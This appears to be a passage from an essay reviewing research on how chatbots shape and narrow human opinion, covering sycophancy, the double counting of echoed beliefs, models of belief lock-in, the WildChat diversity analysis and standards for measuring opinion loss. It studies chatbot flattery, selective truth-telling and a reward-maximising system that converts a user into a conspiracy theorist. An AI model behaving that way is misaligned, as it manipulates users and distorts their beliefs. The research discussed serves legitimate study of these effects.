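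Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment covered about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one before they decided. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. With the more flattering chatbot, their choices were no closer together than without a chatbot, but no further apart either. Of 249 experts surveyed beforehand or alongside the study, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to polarise choices.

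This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions things its user hasn't thought of. On tasks with a right answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Few of the tasks were political, though, and someone choosing how much to invest probably holds on to their initial view less firmly than someone with a settled view of abortion.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is one of the few experiments to measure the spread of opinion directly. In it, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six leading models. The standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not significantly different from the increase in a control group that talked to a chatbot about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. Both measures had fallen in earlier deliberative polls, where people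 discussed the same proposals with one another. Individual answers in the new experiment moved by about a point on average, so opinions can shift a good deal without becoming noticeably more or less varied.

The difference between the two forms of discussion may come from whom people meet. A deliberative poll puts the cyclist and the nurse in the same room, where each has to answer the other. A chatbot talks to them separately, and the two conversations can differ.

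People may also differ in how they respond to chatbots. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. Moderates seemed easier to convince, while some people with extreme views appeared to become more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. The evidence is exploratory, but a chatbot that persuades only moderates could leave fewer people holding compromise positions while extreme views survive. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that represented the participant's own party or the other one, and found the effect stated in its title. A chatbot that defies partisan expectations may therefore reduce hostility that one matching them would leave unchanged.

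Commercial pressure could make chatbots more flattering, but the evidence on what users want is mixed. In a study by Rathje and colleagues, participants preferred flattering chatbots to disagreeable ones. In one by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants found an extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Both results make sense if people like agreement only up to a point, and current models have already reached it.

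Almost all of these effects come from a single conversation. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people through five days of relationship advice in *Tailored to you*, and found that several changes in how people saw the AI were explained better by repeated exposure than by personalisation. Nobody has run a comparable trial on political opinion long enough to show whether people return to their original views between conversations.

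### Anchors across generations

Even a firm anchor lasts only as long as the person who holds it. In the formulas, a conformity of 0.4 leaves 60% of the gap between two residents' views for as long as they live. If their children adopt the views their parents express, and then conform to a chatbot to the same degree, 36% of the original gap remains in the second generation and 22% in the third. With anchoring, the loss would then compound with each generation instead of each conversation. A faithful model would keep each view's share of the city's posts the same throughout, so the loss would be hard to see in a poll.

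Children also form views from their own experience, so variety of opinion wouldn't vanish. As with blending and independent additions, it would settle at a level that depends on how much each generation finds out for itself.

If a young person's first view comes from a chatbot, anchoring would slow any return to variety, because she would give less weight to the driver she meets later. The same can happen to adults when an issue is new to them. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a policy that few of them knew much about. Slanted information strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect.

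Personalisation offers little protection at that stage, because a chatbot can't mirror an opinion its user doesn't have yet. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' tests, only a declared ideology changed the answers much, so a teenager who gives just her age would get roughly the default answer. Her wording might still help. If she grew up hearing the charge called a "tax on drivers", she will probably ask about it in those terms, and a model that responds to loaded wording may give her an answer closer to her family's view than the one it gives a classmate who asks about "clean air".

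## Opinions counted twice, and lock-in

A chatbot can make someone surer of a view without giving her any new reason to hold it. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 75% chance that the city charge will shorten bus journeys, which is odds of 3 to 1. She tells a chatbot, which later repeats her view as its own assessment. If she takes this for an independent opinion, she multiplies her odds by three and becomes 90% sure. If the chatbot then repeats her new odds of 9 to 1 and she makes the same mistake, she reaches 81 to 1, or about 99%, having counted the same evidence four times. Model collapse doesn't describe this effect, because it concerns how often a view appears, not how firmly anyone holds it.

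Discounting the chatbot's answers limits the damage. If she gives them half weight, each echo adds half as much confidence as the last, and her confidence never exceeds 90%.

### What an echo does to one person

An echo of everything a person knows leaves her estimate unchanged and makes her overconfident. A partial echo also makes the estimate worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the expected squared error of someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent:

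$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

Here τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence, λ is the share of that evidence she already has, and T is the total precision she thinks she has. If she has no prior opinion and the chatbot's evidence consists of half of hers and nothing else, listening to it raises her squared error by 11%, because she counts that half twice.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it, and got another example from a chatbot. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found the rule, yet average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. With examples chosen at random from those that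 fit the rule, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 57 points, since most people discovered that their first guess was wrong. A chatbot instructed to confirm each guess had about the same effects as the ordinary one.

Their mathematical analysis shows that if people reason correctly but mistake the echo for fresh evidence, each becomes surer, while the average probability they assign to each hypothesis stays the same across the population. Private echoes could therefore preserve disagreements and make them harder to resolve, and opinions would narrow only if people shared an echo.

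### A whole city with one chatbot

Qiu and colleagues extend double counting to everyone who uses the same model. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and persists while the alternatives have faded or vanished. They hypothesize that the human-AI loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, N agents estimate a quantity with one true value, such as how many minutes the charge would take off an average bus journey. Each agent makes a new, noisy measurement in every round. Agent i's private estimate μ̂ has a precision p, which grows steadily. Agents can't see one another's measurements, only one another's overall beliefs, each of which has an estimate ν̂ and a precision q. They combine the two as if they were independent:

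$$q_{i,t+1} = p_{i,t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{j,t}, \qquad \hat\nu_{i,t+1} = \frac{p_{i,t+1}\,\hat\mu_{i,t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{j,t}\,\hat\nu_{j,t}}{q_{i,t+1}}$$

The weight w_ij is agent i's trust in agent j. At 0, i ignores j. At 1, i takes j's stated precision at face value, and at 0.1, i divides it by ten. For one AI and three people who don't talk to one another, the weights form this trust matrix, with the AI in the top row:

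$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. With N − 1 people instead of three, a belief that travels from them to the AI and back returns with its weight multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the critical point is

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

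At or below this threshold, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Above it, confidence grows exponentially and beliefs settle on a false value. (The theorem as printed refers to the private estimates, which always approach the truth, so it must mean the combined ones.)

With 100 people and one AI, trust above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause lock-in. It happens even if the people and the AI discount each other's stated confidence by a factor of nine. The 100 people supply new measurements in every round, but these don't prevent lock-in because they add evidence at a steady rate, while the repeated counting of the same opinions multiplies its effect. In the theory of model collapse, by contrast, one outside observation per generation was enough to prevent total collapse.

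The theorem establishes only that the final belief is not exactly right. The equations also imply how far off it will be. If the AI has no measurements of its own, the 100-person case works out as follows:

| Trust in each direction | Weight of a belief after one round trip | Rounds of evidence that the final belief is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | No limit |
| 0.09 | 0.81 | No limit |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | About 21 |
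| 0.2 | 4 | About 3 |

Three rounds of evidence from 100 people still amount to about 300 measurements. If a single measurement is typically off by ten minutes, the city would settle on a figure typically off by about 0.6 minutes. Adding people lowers the threshold, but it also makes the locked-in belief more accurate.

Lock-in is much more damaging if the early measurements share a bias or the world changes. With trust at 0.2, a measurement from round 21 counts about a millionth as much as one from round 1. If the council opens a bus lane in round 21, the residents' estimate will hardly move, however many fast journeys they take. But trust can also be too low, because residents then benefit less from each other's measurements. With trust at 0.09, what the other 99 have seen makes each resident's estimate as good as if she had made about 22 times as many measurements herself.

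The threshold for lock-in depends heavily on how the AI combines opinions. With a million users, fixed trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust may fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people can influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averages its users' views, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Giving each person a separate AI that learns only from that person makes lock-in much harder, because λ₁λ₂ must then exceed 1.

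### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each a copy of GPT-4.1-Nano that held a one-sentence opinion on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of a view. One topic was whether population decline is good for future generations. Another was whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model with access to the group's opinions, and then updated their own.

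Another model scored every opinion between 0 and 1. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, opinions began in two camps, with an overall average of about 0.5, and were tightly bunched around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report similar results across eight runs.

The instructions may have produced the extremes. They barred agents from calling an issue complex and required them to take "a unambiguous stance", which makes it hard to choose the middle of the scale. The endpoints also weren't always extreme. One end of the Ginsburg scale was the fairly mild view that her decision was a personal choice that doesn't diminish her legacy.

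Double counting may not have caused the convergence. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, and the published transcripts list only five group opinions in each consultation. Repeated choices from such short lists can eliminate views by chance, as in neutral drift. A run in which the authority couldn't see the agents' opinions would help separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the instructions.

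### The WildChat study

To get evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They first removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, and a clustering program arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with broad groups near the root and specific concepts at the ends of the branches. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

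Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\big[\,|T|\,/\,|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

|T| is the size of the whole tree, and |T_uv| is the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts. The score is 1 if all pairs are unrelated and 0 if all concepts are identical. It is very sensitive to repetition. If one pair in 1,000 repeated the same concept and all other pairs were unrelated, it would fall from 1 to about 0.45. A popular news story could therefore lower it considerably.

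Qiu and colleagues tested whether diversity fell over time and whether it began to fall faster when the website switched to a new version of a model. For the second test they used a regression kink design, which fits separate curves before and after a date and checks whether the slope changes abruptly. Most other influences on users change gradually, so an abrupt change in slope suggests that the new version caused it.

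On the main measure, the slope turned significantly downwards at all three version changes with enough data. Diversity on value-laden topics also fell over the year among GPT-4 conversations, but it rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. Other measures gave mixed results:

| Diversity measure | Trend for GPT-3.5 over the year | Slope after the last GPT-3.5 update | Per-user effect of updates (p-value) |
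|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-laden concepts | Rising | Turned down | 0.07 |
| Lineage, all conversations | Falling | Turned down | 0.50 |
| Lineage, without automated use | Rising | No clear change | 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden | Falling | No clear change | 0.98 |
| Variety of topics, value-laden | No clear trend | No clear change | 0.04 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden | Rising | No clear change | 0.03 |

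The last column comes from regressions on the most active 1% of users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure. These regressions control for each user's identity, language and other characteristics, so a change in who was using the site can't easily explain the results. All six estimates are negative, but only two are statistically significant, and the one for the main measure is not. None of the six has a p-value below about 0.008, the threshold under a standard correction for running six tests, though that correction is strict for measures that overlap so much.

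Even a clear fall in diversity would be weak evidence of lock-in, because the study measures what people write about, not what they think. If a supporter and an opponent of the city charge both mention pollution, the study counts them as alike. A resident's diversity score would also fall if her questions became more focused as she learned to use a chatbot, even if she hadn't changed her mind.

The version dates are also a doubtful marker of retraining on users' opinions. They record when the website switched versions, usually some time after OpenAI released them. A new version can differ in tone, response length, refusals and skill, any of which might change what people ask. A change in the curve's slope at that date could show that a model influences its users, but not that it had learned from them, which the feedback loop also requires.

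Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They suggest an experiment with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers at random. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment or a replication of the WildChat study, so later work mainly concerns the theory.

### Whether people discount the echo

The threshold assumes that people never allow for the AI having learned from them. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, estimated how much people trust an AI and whether they allow for evidence they share with it. They used data on 315 online workers who answered quiz questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an answer from GPT-4o or Llama and could revise their own. The workers gave the AI's information 0.285 of the weight that an ideal reasoner would.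 The data rule out that the workers completely ignored the overlap in evidence, but can't establish how well they allowed for it.

That level of trust isn't low enough to prevent lock-in. If 100 people each had a trust of 0.285 in an AI, the AI's trust in each of them would only have to exceed 0.035 for lock-in to occur. The comparison is rough, because the workers were answering quiz questions and the AI hadn't learned from them.

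When many people share a model, correcting for one's own influence on it doesn't help much either. Suppose all 100 residents could perfectly subtract their own past contributions from the chatbot's answer. The threshold in the equations would only move from 100λ₁λ₂ = 1 to 99λ₁λ₂ = 1, because the other 99 residents' reports would still contain the chatbot's earlier answers. To break the loop, the AI would have to learn what people believed before they consulted it, or people would have to report only what they had observed themselves.

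*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether awareness of flattery protects simulated users talking to a flattering chatbot. It measured how often they became 99% sure of something false within 100 rounds. When every answer was flattering, users who didn't suspect flattery became that sure half the time. Users who knew the chatbot might flatter them, and estimated how much from its answers, did so far less often. But when between 10% and 50% of answers were flattering, they were still at significantly more risk than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they noticed the flattery and stopped relying on the chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true statements didn't remove the danger, because it could still select which truths to mention.

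### Other models of the loop

A loop between people and AI doesn't always produce runaway confidence. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who average their neighbours' beliefs with an AI's answer, while the AI repeatedly updates towards a weighted average of people's beliefs. The weights always add up to one and neither people nor the AI track confidence, so a belief can't gain weight just by passing between them. People reach a consensus with or without the AI, but the AI can move that consensus away from what the original evidence supports, for instance by giving more influence to a majority whose members mostly listen to each other.

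In this model, some ranges of training weights reliably improve the consensus across different social networks if the AI retrains slowly enough, but none do if it retrains too quickly. Several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning at any retraining speed. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, find a threshold more like the one in the lock-in model, above which errors grow and below which they die out. Their basic equations, before any regulation, imply that errors die out when

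$$(1-\delta)\,[(1-\mu)\,\alpha + \mu] < 1$$

where δ is the share of error that people remove by checking, μ the share of their information that comes from AI, and α the factor by which their social network amplifies errors. The speed of retraining drops out. More surprisingly, AI use can stabilise the system. If α is 1.2 and δ is 0.1, errors grow when 30% of information comes from AI but die out when 60% does. This happens because the AI in these equations passes on the average error unchanged, while people exaggerate it. A model that sharpens what it learns would behave differently.

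### When there is no single true value

All these models assume one right answer, which may exist for bus journeys but doesn't for how much the city *should* charge. Suppose instead that the cyclist who wants a £20 charge and the nurse who wants £4 are both right about their own interests, and their "measurements" are daily reminders of those interests. If both still treat the chatbot's answer as evidence about what they themselves should want, the lock-in equations imply that the gap between them settles at

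$$1 - (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

of its original size, or at zero above the threshold. With 100 people, trust of 0.05 in each direction leaves £12 of the £16 gap, and trust of 0.09 leaves only £3. Below the threshold, then, people behave like the anchored residents of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Above it, the anchor fails, because their confidence in the shared answer outgrows their confidence in their own experience.

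The nurse has good reason to resist this. She knows that most users don't start work before the first bus, so she learns little from their agreement about what would suit her, and she should put almost no trust in the chatbot on this question. She is more easily misled about the factual claims behind her opinion, such as whether the council will spend the money on earlier buses. If the chatbot keeps repeating her and the other residents' own guess about that back to them, she could come to support a £10 charge with great confidence, even though nobody in the city had checked the council's plans.

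## What counts as loss when human opinion is the target

Whether the nurse has lost anything by coming to support a £10 charge depends on the standard of comparison. Research on model collapse usually uses a fixed standard. Xu and colleagues, for example, define collapse as an estimate drifting away from a true value that never changes. Five of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues collected concern distributions that lose their original shape, so each needs an original for comparison. Unlike Darwin's word counts, which stay the same however many trigram models a researcher trains, a city's opinions can change while a developer is training on them, partly because of the models.

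### A perfect match with a changed city

A distributionally pluralistic model, in the sense of Sorensen and colleagues, matches the answers of a chosen population. To test this, researchers can measure the distance between the model's answers and a survey. One simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

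It equals the smallest share of people who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose that after several years of chatbot use, support for the all-day charge rises from 60 to 75 percent, while support for the rush-hour charge falls from 30 to 22 percent and support for no charge falls from 10 to 3 percent. The developer surveys the residents and trains a new model that reproduces these shares exactly. Its distance from the survey is zero, a perfect score. Its distance from the original split is 0.15 (half of 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.07), and the share of residents opposed to any charge has fallen by 70 percent. A model that still answered in the original proportions would be 0.15 away from the new survey, so the developer would judge it worse.

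According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few researchers have yet tried to train models to match a distribution of human values. Those who do must choose a target distribution. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says they should state whose judgments define success. A survey of residents, for instance, leaves out commuters who would pay the charge but live elsewhere. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that opinion distributions also reflect social inequality and shift over time. Because opinions shift, the target must specify when they were measured as well as whose they were.

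Overton pluralism, in which a model presents every reasonable answer, doesn't avoid the problem. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable answers by polling, perhaps with a minimum level of support. If the minimum were 5%, the model would mention "never" before the shift and leave it out afterwards.

### Stable predictions and good outcomes

A bank that thinks a customer may default charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model θ, and ℓ for the model's error, and then distinguish two goals:

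$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\, E_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta\, E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error of all models when each is tested on the data its own use would produce.

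One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to the city. Without any forecast, 60% of cyclists and 40% of drivers would support the charge. A published forecast raises support by a quarter of a point for every point it is above 50%, and lowers it by the same amount for every point below. The stable model forecasts 63% for cyclists, and 63% of them support the charge. The optimal model forecasts 70%, and 65% of them support it. The optimal model's forecast is five points too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's because publishing it moves cyclists closer to agreement, which makes each of them easier to predict.

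Neither goal measures whether the influence was good for the city. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an extreme case in which actual support always ends up about one point nearer to 50% than the forecast. A forecaster who stays around 50% is right on average but has the highest possible squared error, since nobody can tell which individuals will be supporters. Forecasting 100% gives the lowest possible error, because 99% of people then support the charge. Judged by accuracy, the nearly unanimous city is the better outcome, but a pluralist would probably prefer the evenly divided one.

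Measuring the distance between two distributions has a different flaw. If residents copy a chatbot that matches them, every split of opinion is stable and scores zero, including one in which everybody wants the all-day charge. Wei and colleagues prove something similar for generators whose users' tastes drift. Without real data, any single output can end up as the only one the generator produces and the one its users like best. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that researchers often aim for stability because it is easier to certify. A developer can check for a match with one survey, but to find out whether another model would have led to a better city, they would have to know what would have happened with that model.

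### Preferences that AI can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should satisfy when it can change them. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings will convert him if it expects to deal with him for at least three rounds.

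Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him that way and pull him back if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious rules allows an action only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to having no AI, and in this example no action meets that condition.

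### Four reference distributions

Four of those rules correspond roughly to four standards for judging a city's opinions. The figures here are invented:

| Reference distribution | All day | Rush hour | Never | Distance from a model that answers 75, 22 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views before AI | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Views reported now | 75% | 22% | 3% | 0 |
| Views people would have held without AI | 64% | 29% | 7% | 0.11 |
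| Views held after reflection | 70% | 22% | 8% | 0.05 |

**Views before AI.** This standard stays fixed, as in research on model collapse, and no chatbot has influenced it. The data already exist for older questions, in dated surveys and archives. Its weakness is that people have good reasons to change their minds. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who adapt to changing conditions while their AI assistants pull them back towards a moving average of their past values. In the long run, each person's values are behind the conditions by

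$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}$$

rounds, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which it updates, and w the speed at which the person adapts. With the default settings of their simulation, people are 40 rounds behind, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant updated a tenth as fast, they would be 220 rounds behind, and if it never updated, they would fall further behind for ever. The model assumes that one set of values suits the conditions best at any given time. That is plausible for the price of a congestion charge, but much less so for the question of whether streets should be free to use.

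**Views reported now.** Using current opinion respects people's authority over their own views, and elections work the same way. The data are also the cheapest to collect, because an ordinary survey is enough. But under this standard, any influence on opinion before the survey is accepted, so a developer can score well by changing the public instead of the model. The survey can also shape the answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A resident who has never thought about the charge may have no opinion to measure, with or without AI.

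Loss can be measured against the views people would have held without AI. This standard separates the effect of AI from that of other events. In the table, opposition would have fallen from 10% to 7% anyway, perhaps because the council opened a new bus route. Of the total shift of 0.15, other causes account for 0.04 and AI for 0.11. Lee and Zrnic (2026) analyse such mixtures of model-driven and outside change in *Partially Performative Prediction*, and argue that real shifts are rarely purely one or the other.

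This standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe the city without AI. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that records of people's behavior under one system don't readily show what they would have wanted if they had used another from the start. The best data would come from comparable towns that adopt chatbots at different times, but people in different towns talk to each other and read the same news. Under this standard, AI also gets no credit for improving anyone's views.

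Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about recovering the part of people's behaviour that doesn't depend on the model. Say the average charge that residents ask for is 70% their own fixed preference of £10 and 30% the model's latest recommendation. The first model recommends £5, so the average in a survey is £8.50. The retrained model recommends £8.50, and the average in the next survey is £9.55. Raising the recommendation by £3.50 raised the average by £1.05, so the model's weight must be 0.3. Two rounds of retraining are therefore enough to subtract the model's influence and recover the £10 preference.

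Hardt also shows that this calculation fails when outside conditions change between rounds. If a new bus route raised the residents' own preference to £11 before the second survey, the developer would wrongly infer £12. The method fails more seriously if residents no longer hold their original preferences and instead blend from their latest view. The second survey would find £8.50 again, and the developer would conclude that the model had no influence and that residents had wanted £8.50 all along.

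**Views held after reflection.** The standard is what people would think after hearing the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side. By this standard, AI can improve opinion, and views that people hold only because they keep hearing them count for less. But somebody has to choose the facts and arguments and decide how much reflection is enough, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a moral choice. Reflection also doesn't settle everything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes changes that come from learning or reasoning from changes of value, which leave a person no better informed.

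To estimate reflective opinion, researchers could give a random panel of residents time to question advocates of all three policies, check the facts and then answer in private. Running several panels with different organisers and speaking orders would help show how much the result depends on those choices. If one panel ended up with 4% opposed to any charge and another with 15%, there would be no single reflective distribution to use.

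The table also shows why anyone who cares about rare views has to check their shares as well as the overall distance. AI moved the city closer to its reflective views overall, to a distance of 0.05 instead of 0.07. But it left opposition to any charge five points below its reflective share, when it would have been only one point below without AI.

### Four hard cases

The standards disagree most clearly about why a view disappeared. In each of these cases, a chatbot helps to make a view rarer:

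| What fades | Views before AI | Views reported now | Views without AI | Views after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief that the charge's cameras record conversations | Loss | No loss | Loss, unless it would have faded anyway | No loss |
| A prejudice, that churchgoers should be exempt but people going to a mosque should not | Loss | No loss | Loss, unless it would have faded anyway | Probably no loss |
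| A minority moral view that charging for a public street is wrong, which nobody voices any more | Loss | No loss | Loss, unless it would have faded anyway | Loss, if people would hold it after hearing the case for it |
| A nurse's opposition to the charge, after a sound argument about ambulance delays | Loss | No loss | Loss, unless she would have met the argument elsewhere | No loss |

Every change counts as a loss under the first standard, and none does under the second. The third standard classifies changes by their cause, so it treats the nurse's new understanding the same as the silence about public streets. Only the reflection standard distinguishes the third case from the others, and it is also the hardest to measure.

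Chatbots can make false beliefs fade, and it would be strange to count that as damage to human opinion. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Prejudice is less straightforward. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model matching the distribution of public opinion will repeat a harmful view as often as people hold it. Reflection may reduce the prejudice against mosques, but some people might still hold it after hearing every argument. A developer may be right to exclude these people's view, but would then be applying a personal moral standard rather than describing what people think.

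A pluralist should worry most about the moral view that nobody voices, since nobody has refuted it. It is also the view a reflective panel is most likely to miss. Residents can consider the argument about public streets only if an organiser finds it in an old letter or a panel member happens to think of it.

One could ask the nurse whether she approves of how her mind changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) proposes considering such "preference-change preferences", and cites the view that influence is manipulative when it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. By that standard, a clear explanation of ambulance delays would be acceptable, but a chatbot wearing her down by repeating itself would not. But her approval afterwards is weak evidence, because Bob would also approve of having become a conspiracy theorist. It would help to know beforehand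 what kinds of persuasion she accepts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that developers need to understand how a preference changed before they can decide whether to follow it.

### When narrowing is progress

If people's opinions respond to good reasons, sharing those reasons should sometimes make people agree more. The belief that smoking is harmless became rare because the evidence was against it, and a measure that counts every vanished view as a loss would count this as a failure of public health. Societies also narrow opinion on purpose. Kanwal and Tran give the examples of moral education and health campaigns, which institutions openly use to shape what people want. On this argument, AI that helps a city abandon its mistakes faster is useful, and the smaller number of views is a sign that it's working.

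I find this convincing as an objection to treating variety as good in itself, but nothing in the ordinary loop distinguishes progress from repetition. If residents pass on opposition to the charge only 77% as readily as other views, it falls from 10% to 3% in five rounds. The figures are the same whether residents have found a flaw in the case against the charge or just hear that case less often. Their posts, ratings and survey answers may also look the same, and the next model learns from them in the same way. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob when they say that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the AI's influence seem desirable.

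People confused popularity with merit long before AI. For factual questions, the old remedy still applies, which is to check claims against something outside the discussion, such as the council's traffic counts. For questions of value, an experiment could at least show whether the content of the arguments matters. Researchers could randomly assign residents to chatbots that argue for or against the charge with equal skill, let everyone hear the other side a few weeks later, and then ask for their views. If people mostly end up on whichever side they heard first, the order of exposure is determining their views. If most end up on the same side regardless of the order, the arguments are probably influencing their views to some extent, though a persuasive argument can still be a bad one.

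It also helps to separate how many people hold a view from whether others can find it. A city can give up an opinion for good reasons and still keep a record of it and of the case against it. Keeping that record takes little effort and lets people reconsider if they turn out to have been wrong.

Developers could go further and guarantee some views a minimum share of a model's output. Wei and colleagues designed a mix of real training data to keep each of four classes of picture above 8% of the output, even though users initially preferred another class. A third real data was enough when it favoured the four protected classes, whereas half real data, balanced evenly between classes, had left all four short of that share. The method works for any list of classes, so developers applying it to opinion would still have to decide which views to list. They could guarantee 8% to the false belief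 about the cameras as easily as to the view that streets should be free, and a view that everyone has forgotten would get no share because nobody could list it.
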